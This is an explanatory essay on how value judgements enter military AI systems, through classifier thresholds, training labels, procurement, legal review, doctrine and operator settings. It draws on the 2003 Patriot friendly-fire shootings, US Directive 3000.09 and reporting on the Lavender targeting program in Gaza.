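# Who puts values into military AI systems, and can morality be written in code?

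## What does it mean for a military AI system to have values?

Military AI systems are computer programs that armed forces use to find and identify targets, recommend actions, steer weapons and handle related staff work. Many of them learn from examples. People put judgements about what matters into every one of these systems, such as how sure a unit must be before it strikes and which mistakes are worse than others. Engineers, defence ministries, suppliers, commanders and operators each make some of those judgements, and they rarely see each other's. Someone who says that such a system "has values" usually means that somebody's priorities have ended up in the software and will shape what happens when a unit uses it, not that the machine cares about anything. Philosophers of technology have long disputed whether that is literally true or just a loose way of talking about the people involved.

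Diplomats have spent more than ten years discussing the most extreme case, weapons that attack without anyone approving the strike. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts arms such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva in November 2026 and gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

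### Where judgements enter a drone

A hypothetical small armed drone, built from ordinary technology, watches a road. Its camera feeds a classifier, a program that sorts things into classes. The classifier gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the vehicle is to be hostile (a truck carrying rockets, for example, rather than a farmer's pickup).

Some of the judgements are written as explicit rules, such as "Do not attack within 200 metres of a hospital." Somebody chose 200 metres rather than 500 and decided whether a two-room clinic counts as a hospital. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a software component that blocks a proposed lethal action unless it satisfies encoded constraints, uses rules like this. The system also has a threshold, the score above which the drone attacks or alerts its operator. It is stored in a settings file and looks much like the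 other numbers there.

Earlier, during training, the learning process maximises or minimises a quantity called the objective function. A common choice is accuracy, the share of vehicles that the classifier sorts correctly. This choice is not neutral, though it sounds so, because it gives the same weight to mistaking a pickup for a rocket truck as to mistaking a rocket truck for a pickup. And if one vehicle in a hundred on that road is hostile, a program that labels every vehicle harmless is 99 per cent accurate but never finds a hostile one.

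Values also enter through the training images. The classifier learns from images that people have labelled hostile or civilian, and the labellers had to decide how to label a pickup with two armed men in the back, or an ambulance that a militia is using. Whoever wrote their instructions settled a partly legal question, and the labels don't show how it was decided.

Philosophers of science have a general argument for why nobody can avoid this. The data never single out one model, so the choice must also depend on other things, including values. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, finds that some versions of the argument reach this conclusion too quickly, because considerations that concern only knowledge also guide the design of learning algorithms. He still supports the conclusion, since turning those considerations into working software involves other kinds of judgement.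 For the drone, a modest version of the argument is enough, because the labels are value-laden whether or not every line of the training code is.

### The terms of law and command

If the drone attacks once a score crosses the threshold, it is an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action after a person activates it. If the drone instead draws a red box on the operator's screen and waits, it is a decision-support system, software that recommends or ranks targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person.

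Governments have not agreed on that first definition in international forums, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons by whether sensor processing or human input selects the target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American practice, defines them by whether an operator has to intervene after activation. These definitions are close enough for most purposes. They exclude a remotely piloted drone whose operator makes the targeting decisions, but include some weapons that contain no AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also notes. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where.

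The same classifier can serve in either role, and the boundary between the two is moving. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the new text treats systems in which a human initiates the action as current practice and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Washington think tank CSIS calls for a wider definition that treats the software-run chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

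Whether a system is labelled autonomous or advisory matters less to the question of values than one might expect. A threshold that is too low produces wrongful strikes if the system acts on its own and wrongful recommendations if it advises a person. How often the person catches the bad recommendations is a separate question.

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies in both cases. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The drone's score is relevant only to distinction, because it contains no information about who is standing beside the truck or what destroying it would achieve.

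Armed forces add their own limits. Rules of engagement are orders from military authorities that state when and how troops may use force in an operation. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and limits, which guides subordinates when plans fail. A lawful strike can still break the rules of engagement if that week's orders allow fire only in self-defence. A strike can also comply with both the law and the rules of engagement but defeat the commander's intent, for example by blocking a road that the commander wanted open. The 2012 version of the US directive listed the law of war, the rules of engagement and commander's intent separately in its definition of an "unintended engagement", which the Federation of American Scientists quotes. The 2023 version places the duty to comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement on commanders and operators, as Garamone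 reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

### Are the values in the machine or only in its users?

Putting the duty on people fits the view that technology is neutral. A knife can kill someone or peel an orange, and on this view only the use is good or bad. Pitt (2014) gives the main defence of this view in *Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill*. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, of the kind that moves people to act, and it is hard to see how a bridge could contain such an endorsement.

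Critics of the idea that technology is value-neutral often cite the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. The planner Robert Moses supposedly designed them to keep buses, and the Black passengers who relied on buses, from reaching the beaches, though historians dispute the story. Pitt challenges these critics to point to the value in the blueprint. "There are lots of numbers in those blue prints", he says in a passage Miller quotes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, and the height of the bridge looks no more like a value than the depth of the roadbed does.

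Miller answers that a value can be present without being easy to see. Moses's bridges, if the story is true, worked because nobody noticed them. He also drops Pitt's definition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, and counts as a value anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. On his test, an artefact embodies a value if its function is laden with that value, if it needs certain physical features to perform the function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. City benches with high bars between the seats seem to pass, because the bars stop homeless people from lying down and it is hard to think what else they are for. Sometimes the values don't have to be inferred because designers write them into the design documents, as they do in value sensitive design, a method that brings moral questions into engineering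 from the start.

Other philosophers argue from experience that a gun turns the person who holds it into a potential gunman. Miller is wary of this argument because the M-16 he carried for about three years of military service, in a non-combat role, felt to him like a heavy broomstick. John Danaher, in an essay for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, discusses an argument that looks stronger: a technology changes how easy each option is, and so changes what people do even when their values stay the same. Guns make one kind of killing much more likely. The slogan that people do the killing is harder to defend for autonomous weapons, because nobody pulls a trigger at the particular target the weapon hits.

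Neither view of whether weapons have values has to excuse anyone. A defender of neutrality can say that talk of a weapon's values excuses the shooter, and Danaher remarks that neutrality seems to excuse the inventor. But the commander has the same legal duties whatever the engineers did, and the people who wrote the labelling instructions share responsibility too. Pitt's question about the numbers is still a good one, and for the drone it has an unusually exact answer, which requires defining some terms first.

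### Intended, embodied and realised values

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes three things that "the system's values" can mean. Intended values are those the designers aim at. Embodied values are those the system serves when people use it properly, because its designers built it to serve them. Realised values are those that result from actual use. A badly designed pacemaker is intended to promote well-being but doesn't embody that value. Someone can use a bread knife to kill, even though it wasn't designed for killing.

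Suppose the drone's designers intend to protect civilians but train the classifier on too little footage, so it mistakes tractors with raised loaders for rocket launchers. The drone then doesn't embody the value they intended. Now suppose they design it well for open desert and say so in the manual, but a brigade flies it over a market town. This design does embody the protection of civilians, but the brigade's use fails to realise it. The brigade can fix the second problem by changing how it uses the drone, but careful use won't repair the faulty classifier in the first. One bad strike doesn't show which problem a force has, since a sound system can still fail in freak conditions.

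The requirement of intention is the awkward part of van de Poel's account. If nobody chose the drone's threshold and the software shipped with a default, the design would still make certain outcomes more likely, just as a chosen threshold would. But on his account it would embody no value in that respect, because nobody designed for one. He keeps the requirement because without it the bread knife would embody killing, along with everything else anyone might do with it. When an unintended harm keeps recurring, he thinks the designers have a duty to redesign the system, and that it should be described as failing to embody the value that would prevent the harm.

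Michael Klenk argues in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* that tying an artefact's values to its designers' intentions makes those values opaque. He would look instead at which actions the artefact makes more likely in the circumstances. For weapons, his approach seems better, at least in practice, because many people design a military system, much of the paperwork is secret, and an inspector can test what a drone tends to do without knowing what its designers intended. A workable compromise is to say that a system embeds a value when its design tends to serve or respect that value in intended use. Under this definition, a bread knife doesn't embed killing just because someone could kill with it, and nobody has to investigate the designers' motives.

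### The exchange rate inside a threshold

Pitt wanted to know which of the numbers is the value. In the drone's settings file, the value is the threshold, and algebra shows why. Let p be the probability that a vehicle is hostile, F the loss from a wrongful strike, and M the loss from missing a hostile vehicle. For now, correct outcomes have zero loss.

- Expected cost of attacking: (1 − p) × F
- Expected cost of holding fire: p × M
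- Attacking is cheaper when (1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to **p > F / (F + M)**

The standard rule is to take the action with the lowest expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version and notes that costs need not be money. Under this rule, it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. A bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, and the drone may hold fire on a truck that is 95 per cent likely to be hostile.

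With F = 99 and M = 1, the threshold is 0.99. With F = 9, it is 0.90. Someone who finds the threshold in the settings file can therefore work out the relative weight given to the two errors. At 0.99, one wrongful strike counts for as much as 99 missed hostiles, and at 0.90, for as much as nine. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90, though it looks like a minor adjustment, raises the share of vehicles right at the cut-off that are not hostile from one in a hundred to one in ten. No such weighting can be worked out from the camera's focal length.

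Leaving the number at its default does not avoid the choice. Standard learning methods aim at accuracy, and Elkan points out that they implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, where F equals M. Few ministers would sign a statement that killing a family in a pickup is exactly as bad as letting one rocket truck go by, but a team could build that judgment into a system by accepting the default.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M. Multiplying both by a thousand leaves it unchanged, so it can't show whether F stood for the lives of the people in the pickup or for the bad press. The formula also leaves out the harm a strike can do to bystanders even when the truck really is hostile. If that harm is C, the condition for striking becomes p > F / (F + M − C). With F = 9, M = 1 and C = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.90 to about 0.95, and once C reaches M, no degree of certainty about the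 truck justifies the strike. A perfectly identified target can therefore still be the wrong one to attack, though this is not the legal test of proportionality, which depends on whether the harm is excessive.

Engineers can be kept out of such choices only in part. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should supply probabilities and leave the weighing of outcomes to whoever has to act, because the stakes differ when a doctor gives a vaccine to a child and a vet gives the same vaccine to a monkey. On that division of labour, the engineers supply p and the commander sets F and M. The ideal is attractive, but the labels and the objective function have already shaped p.

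All of this also requires p to be well calibrated: of the vehicles that score 0.99, 99 in a hundred must really be hostile. If only 90 are, a commander who asked for 99 to 1 is getting 9 to 1 at the cut-off, and nothing on the screen shows it. In van de Poel's terms the intended value and the embodied one have come apart. Elkan reports that one common type of classifier gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while mostly ranking cases in the right order, and he advises finding the working threshold by experiment. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, likewise treats the formula as safe only for a calibrated model and a large, representative data set. (Its example concerns bad loans, and it gives the threshold as 1/5 where error costs of 1 and 5 make it 1/6. The slip is an easy one.)

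Representative data may be the harder condition to meet. Suppose half the vehicles in the training set were hostile, but the drone flies over a road where one in a hundred is. Even if both kinds of vehicle look just as they did in training, a score of 0.99 becomes a 0.5 probability that the vehicle is hostile after Elkan's correction for the changed base rate, although everyone took 0.99 to be a strict threshold.

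Some people will reject the whole exercise, however good the calibration, because they think some duties can't be weighed against other outcomes. A soldier who refrains from shooting a civilian hasn't calculated that the civilian is worth 99 trucks, and no number of escaped trucks would make the shooting permissible. Raising F doesn't capture this objection. As F grows, the threshold approaches 1, and an infinite F forbids every strike that carries any doubt. That would rule out most of what armies do, and the law of war doesn't demand it.

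A better way to model such a duty is to have the software exclude certain targets first, whatever their score, and apply the threshold only to the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross urged states at Geneva to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target humans, Anews reported. Such a ban would exclude people on foot as targets for the drone, whatever their score.

The problem remains for trucks. Anyone who permits strikes under uncertainty accepts some chance of hitting the wrong truck, and the formula converts that chance into a ratio whether or not anyone thought of it as a trade-off. An objector can answer that accepting a risk is different from trading a life, since drivers accept a risk to pedestrians without deciding what a pedestrian's life is worth. That seems right about what drivers have in mind, but someone still has to enter a number in the drone's settings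 file.

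## Who decides what between the first requirement and the moment of use?

Many people have usually shaped the threshold before someone types it into the drone's settings file. A staff officer may have asked for a certain detection rate years earlier, and a lawyer may have cleared the drone on the assumption that units would fly it over open desert. Each person tends to pass a number or a document to the next without the reasons for it.

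### From the requirement to the finished software

The chain starts with a requirement, the document in which an armed service states what it wants to buy. Suppose it says that the classifier must flag at least 95 per cent of hostile vehicles and at most 1 per cent of harmless ones. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is hostile, 10,000 passing vehicles include 100 hostile ones and 9,900 harmless ones. A classifier that just meets the requirement flags 95 of the hostile vehicles and 99 of the harmless ones, so slightly more than half of its alerts are wrong. If half the traffic were hostile, only about one alert in a hundred would be wrong. The officer who wrote the two percentages decided, perhaps without noticing, how many false alerts a unit would have to accept. The engineers can't tell from the percentages what share of hostile traffic the officer had in mind.

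The Pentagon wants to shorten this part of the chain. A memo of 30 September 2026 created Project Agincourt, which coordinates American spending on autonomous systems, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project's leaders plan to connect robotics companies directly with military units and choose which systems to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. A soldier could then tell an engineer which road matters. But somebody still has to decide how to score the competitions, and a score based on vehicles destroyed per hour would favour a drone with a low threshold.

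Engineers and data labellers come next. They choose the labels and decide what to count, and soldiers' lives can depend on what they count. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, describes software that some units in Iraq used to pick the safest convoy routes from reports of attacks and other incidents. It recommended a road on which attackers then killed American soldiers. The road had been one of the most dangerous in the area, so convoys had stopped using it and there were no recent attacks to report. In effect, the software treated a lack of reports as a sign of safety. A design that also recorded how many convoys had used each road could have marked this one as unknown. The convoy commander saw the recommended route but could not tell from it what the software counted.

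The supplier's managers decide what to improve in the last months before delivery. They might pay for more footage of crowded towns, which would reduce wrongful alerts there, or for longer range, which looks better in a demonstration. The military's testers receive the finished version and its specifications, but not the list of weaknesses the managers accepted, unless the contract requires it. Managers may also use the contract to limit what a customer can do with the product. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over such limits.

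### Testers, lawyers and the ministry

Testers choose the scenes in which to test the drone and the result that counts as a pass. Suppose they run 300 trials and the drone never attacks a harmless vehicle. By a common statistical rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n, which here is 1 per cent. The drone could therefore still make a wrongful attack in almost one of every hundred such encounters. That estimate applies only to scenes like those in the trials. If the testers left out funerals and market days, the lawyers who receive the report may see the word "passed" and a list of scenes, and they would have to notice the omissions themselves.

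Those lawyers carry out an Article 36 review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The review assesses the weapon in its normal, expected use, so the lawyers' most important value judgement may be how they describe that use. If they write "vehicles in open terrain", the ministry can read the restriction, but it can't easily see how the lawyers would have judged use in a market town, or whether anyone told them that the threshold equates one wrongful strike with nine missed trucks. States don't have to publish these reviews, and most don't.

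The time allowed for review also matters. A Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 on weapons that shoot down drones says that lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. (Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.) The limit on repeat reviews is reasonable when the only change is a new bracket on a gun, but when a supplier has retrained a classifier on new footage, somebody has to decide whether the change is material, and the weapon may look almost the same from the outside.

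The ministry, or in the US the Pentagon's leadership, decides which remaining risks are acceptable and how hard it should be to refuse a request for a weapon. Under the counter-drone memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and every rejected request requires a signed explanation. There is a good argument for this, because soldiers without defences may die while they wait for approval. But an official who has to justify each refusal in writing will probably refuse less often. In the threshold formula, the memo raises M, the penalty for failing to act. Units that receive the weapon will see the approval and its conditions, but they may not see the doubts that somebody overruled.

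### Doctrine, training and the last few seconds

Doctrine is an armed force's official account of how it fights. The people who write it decide, among other things, whether crews should let a machine fire by itself when it can. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons that can run fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. A change in doctrine could therefore make such a weapon autonomous without any change to its software, and the engineers who built it might never hear of it. The American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. According to NDTV, it warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and says that commanders are responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area.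 The people who train crews then teach them to follow the doctrine by habit. If every exercise contains a real attack, the crew learns to react to attacks but gets no practice at recognising a false alarm.

Once the drone reaches a brigade, the commander decides where it may fly and how it may engage, and the operator decides whether to believe the red box. The commander has the manual, the rules of engagement and the conditions of approval, but seldom the labelling instructions. The operator sees only the box and a score, and has perhaps a few seconds to decide. Reports on target-recommendation systems in Gaza suggest that what commanders and operators decide can make a great difference. But they can no longer change some of the most important choices, as two shootings in the Iraq war showed.

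### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system with a radar, missile launchers and a control station. Its software sorts radar tracks into types of aircraft and missile. In automatic mode the software can launch interceptors unless the crew stops it, while in semi-automatic mode the crew has to order the launch.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base there, killing both men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

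In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. It was the Tornado, descending towards its airfield. The software's classification criteria were very broad because they were meant to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. The board thought they should have been tighter and matched to the missiles Iraq actually had. Whoever set the criteria had given far more weight to the risk of missing a missile than to the risk of mistaking a friendly aircraft for one. The symbol the crew saw looked the same whether a track met the criteria narrowly or easily.

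The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic query. Military aircraft carry a device called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", which answers such queries with a code, but the battery received no answer. The board thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the Tornado's equipment, which the two airmen may have had no warning of. The battery could also have queried the aircraft in another IFF mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for it.

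Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew was working largely on its own, with only a relayed voice link to headquarters. It lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which would have shown a line of aircraft returning along the usual route and made this one look less like a missile. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at anything classified as an anti-radiation missile, and the board found those rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide. Its training had focused on generic threats and on reacting quickly, not on the threat from Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

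The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the campaign and published a summary in 2005. It found that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed poorly, as it had in training exercises, and that American air defence systems shared too little of the data they collected. The board also criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, meaning its protocols, displays and software. The protocol was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which makes sense against a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With roughly 4,500 friendly flights for every missile, even a very small chance of misclassifying a friendly aircraft was likely to get somebody killed.

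The operating mode mattered most for the F/A-18. The defence analyst and former Army Ranger Paul Scharre reconstructs that night in *Army of None* (2018). Several Patriot radars near one another had apparently produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officers in charge ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, intending to keep the decision to fire for themselves. But the system was in automatic mode, and readiness was the last condition for a launch, so it fired. The Army had already changed how crews operated Patriot after the Tornado's loss, so the people involved knew the danger in general, but they had missed that an order to make the launchers ready could cause a launch in automatic mode.

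The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it. More control would have helped with the F/A-18. It might not have saved the Tornado, because in that case the Patriot crew did decide to fire, based on a wrong symbol, a missing IFF response and rules that called for self-defense.

### The problem of many hands

Main and Williams might have lived if almost any one of the causes of the Tornado's loss had been absent. Yet the engineer who chose broad criteria wasn't thinking of Kuwait, the people who shipped the radios late weren't deciding anything about friendly aircraft, and the crew followed its rules, according to the British summary. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). When many officials contribute to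 an outcome, each contribution can look too small or too innocent to justify blame, and nobody seems responsible for the outcome.

Thompson prefers to ask of each official whether that person's act or omission helped to cause the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. Ignorance is no excuse if the official ought to have known, and one person's guilt does not shrink because others are guilty too. He rejects putting all the blame on the person at the top, who may have known or controlled little. He also rejects blaming the organisation as a whole, because that treats the clerk who objected in the same way as the one who didn't bother to look.

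His test gives fairly clear answers in the Patriot case. The IFF system had failed in exercises, so the officials who saw those results and could have acted on them can't claim they didn't know. The crew had a minute and no air picture, so its excuse is strong. The engineers are harder to judge. Broad criteria were sensible for a battery facing an unknown enemy, and the engineers needed somebody to tell them, or the Army, that thousands of friendly aircraft would be flying in the same airspace in this war.

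A common reply to the problem is to assign duties at each stage, so that everyone involved is accountable for something specific. Pfaff, who teaches military ethics at the US Army War College, proposes this for AI systems. Acquisition officials, designers, programmers and manufacturers should consider the law and ethics of war in their work, as commanders and operators must. Commanders and operators should know both how the machine works and what it is doing, and should be able to prevent violations, either by authorising each harmful action or by monitoring the system and stopping it. Where nobody can intervene, he would allow only systems that people can trust to perform at least as well as soldiers. He accepts that these weapons could still cause harm for which nobody is accountable (the responsibility gap), but doesn't think this makes them inherently wrong.

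Filler takes a harder line in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, arguing that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and that responsibility belongs with command. His model is the US Navy, where a captain is accountable for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. With a fast autonomous weapon, the commander exercises judgement earlier, when defining the targets and limits. A commander who does this well delegates execution without giving up responsibility. Filler also distinguishes traceability from accountability. A log can show which track the software classified as a missile, but a person still has to answer for relying on that classification.

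The captain's rule guarantees that someone is always answerable, but that person may not be the one who could have prevented the harm. A captain can inspect her bridge and drill her watch officers, but a battery commander in Kuwait couldn't inspect the reasoning behind a missile criterion. Filler himself worries that commanders may become bottlenecks who carry the liability while more senior leaders claim that they knew too little. Assigned duties only work if the people who hold them also receive the relevant knowledge, so perhaps the most useful duty is to write down why a number has the value it has and pass that on.

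The Pentagon has begun to require something like this for AI-assisted software. Under guidance in force since 8 September 2026, development teams remain fully accountable for such code and must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The record would help an investigator, but it need not explain why a team preferred one kind of error to another.

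Responsibility is clearer when one person can say the decision was theirs. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls authorising his platoon to fire during a long battle in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the target was the enemy, but the fire hit two of his own Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Ramos concludes that machines may inform such decisions but must not take them over in close ground combat. His story also gives some reason to doubt that human judgement prevents this kind of error, since he had people he trusted around him and several reports that agreed.

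### What engineers think their part is

Duties assigned at each stage also depend on whether the people there accept them, and there is little evidence about defence engineers. The better-known surveys covered AI specialists in general. Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers and found that 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of Georgetown University (2020) surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States and found that most were positive or neutral about working with the Pentagon. The two results are compatible, because people seem to object to particular uses more than to the military as a customer.

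Neither survey shows whether engineers at arms companies see a threshold as a moral decision or as a parameter that the customer will check. People who strongly object to weapons work have probably avoided it or left, so those who remain may differ from both samples. When Google's employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse surveillance footage, the company withdrew from it. Pfaff worries that such refusals deprive the Pentagon of expertise it needs. It may also lose the people most likely to ask what a default setting means. Interviews inside defence companies would reveal more about how these engineers see their work than another general survey, but the companies would have to allow them.

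### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, number 3000.09, is the most detailed public attempt to distribute these duties. The Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define what level is appropriate. Designers must also build weapons that complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If a weapon can't do so, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see what state the system is in and switch functions on and off. An interface doesn't meet this requirement if an officer can't tell from it that "ready" means "fire".

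Testers have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. Lawyers review it, and the armed services must keep training and doctrine up to date so that operators understand what it can and can't do. Commanders and operators must use it with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety rules.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from a panel of senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that under the earlier version of the directive, the officials had to certify that a weapon met 11 additional requirements, and that no part of the Pentagon had tried to get a weapon through this review. CSIS reads this as proof of how demanding the review is, but it could equally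 mean that programmes stayed within the categories that don't need approval.

One exempt category covers weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attack under an operator's supervision, without targeting people. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield would seem to qualify. There are sensible reasons for the exemption, since missiles arrive too fast for much deliberation and crews have used such defences for decades. But Patriot is also the system in the best-documented case of friendly aircrew being killed because of software and procedure. Under the exemption, it could reach a unit without the highest level of review, although the rules on design, testing and legal review would still apply.

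The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive most of the senior review in cases of urgent military need, Breaking Defense reports. Congress has since passed a law that requires the Pentagon to notify its defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Outsiders learn much less. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. The directive still sets out who must do what better than most of what other states have published, but outsiders can't check whether anyone has performed those duties.

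The text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires an update within 90 days and a review every year. The stated aims are to keep up with rapidly changing AI and to make sure that the AI systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command". In a letter to Hegseth a week later (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he was particularly concerned about friendly fire and warned that adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating systems that the military had fielded in haste.

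The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No new version seems to have become public by mid-November, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so a supplier's engineers may not be able to read all of the policy their system has to follow.

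## How do commanders and operators change the values of a finished system?

An armed force can still change how a weapon or a targeting program behaves after the supplier has delivered it. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes how captains configure Aegis, the American system that defends warships against aircraft and missiles. A captain decides in advance which radar tracks Aegis should treat as threats, and whether it may fire at them by itself or must wait for the crew. A captain near a busy air route can require the crew to order every shot, while one who expects a volley of missiles can let Aegis fire by itself. The software is the same in both cases, but requiring an order considerably reduces the risk to a stray airliner.

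Armed forces rarely publish such settings. The most detailed public account of how much they can matter comes from Gaza, and the Israeli military disputes important parts of it.

### Lavender

On 3 April 2024 two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, released an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. According to the investigation, *‘Lavender’*, the army used a program of that name to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program was trained on data about known members, then searched for similar patterns among other people in Gaza and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

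The officers said staff had checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that about 90 per cent were connected to the groups. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a junior target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army reportedly allowed a strike to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

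The Conversation describes two other programs that worked alongside Lavender. Habsora, also called the Gospel, suggests buildings to bomb. A tracking system called Where's Daddy? alerts the military when a person on Lavender's list has gone home, often to his family.

### What the software did and what people chose

If the officers' account is right, Lavender produced a ranked list and people made most of the decisions that turned it into air strikes. One of those decisions was where to set the threshold for marking someone. An officer told Abraham that the number of marked people changed all the time, because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers. This is the same kind of threshold as the one in the drone's settings file, except that staff could change it during the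 war. The 90 per cent figure doesn't apply to a longer list, because the people added by a lower threshold resemble known members less closely than those already on it.

The civilian limit wasn't part of Lavender at all, and it may have mattered more than the program's errors. Suppose the army strikes ten junior men on the list. With an error rate of 10 per cent, about one of them is the wrong man. With a limit of 15, the army has also permitted the deaths of up to 150 other people. That is a ceiling and not an average, and many strikes would come nowhere near it. But halving Lavender's error rate would have spared one wrongly marked man in every 20 strikes, along with whoever was with him, while lowering the limit from 15 to 5 would have ruled out every strike that planners expected to kill between six and 15 civilians. (A fixed limit isn't the legal test of proportionality either.)

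The effect of a limit also depends on how staff count people. The officers said a program estimated how many people were in a house from its pre-war residents and the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as five people, so a strike could go ahead under a limit of five even if the whole family had stayed.

Where's Daddy? is the clearest example of how the same software can serve opposite values. A commander alerted that a man has gone home to his children could wait until he leaves. The officers said the army used the alerts to decide when to bomb, because men on the list were easier to find at home.

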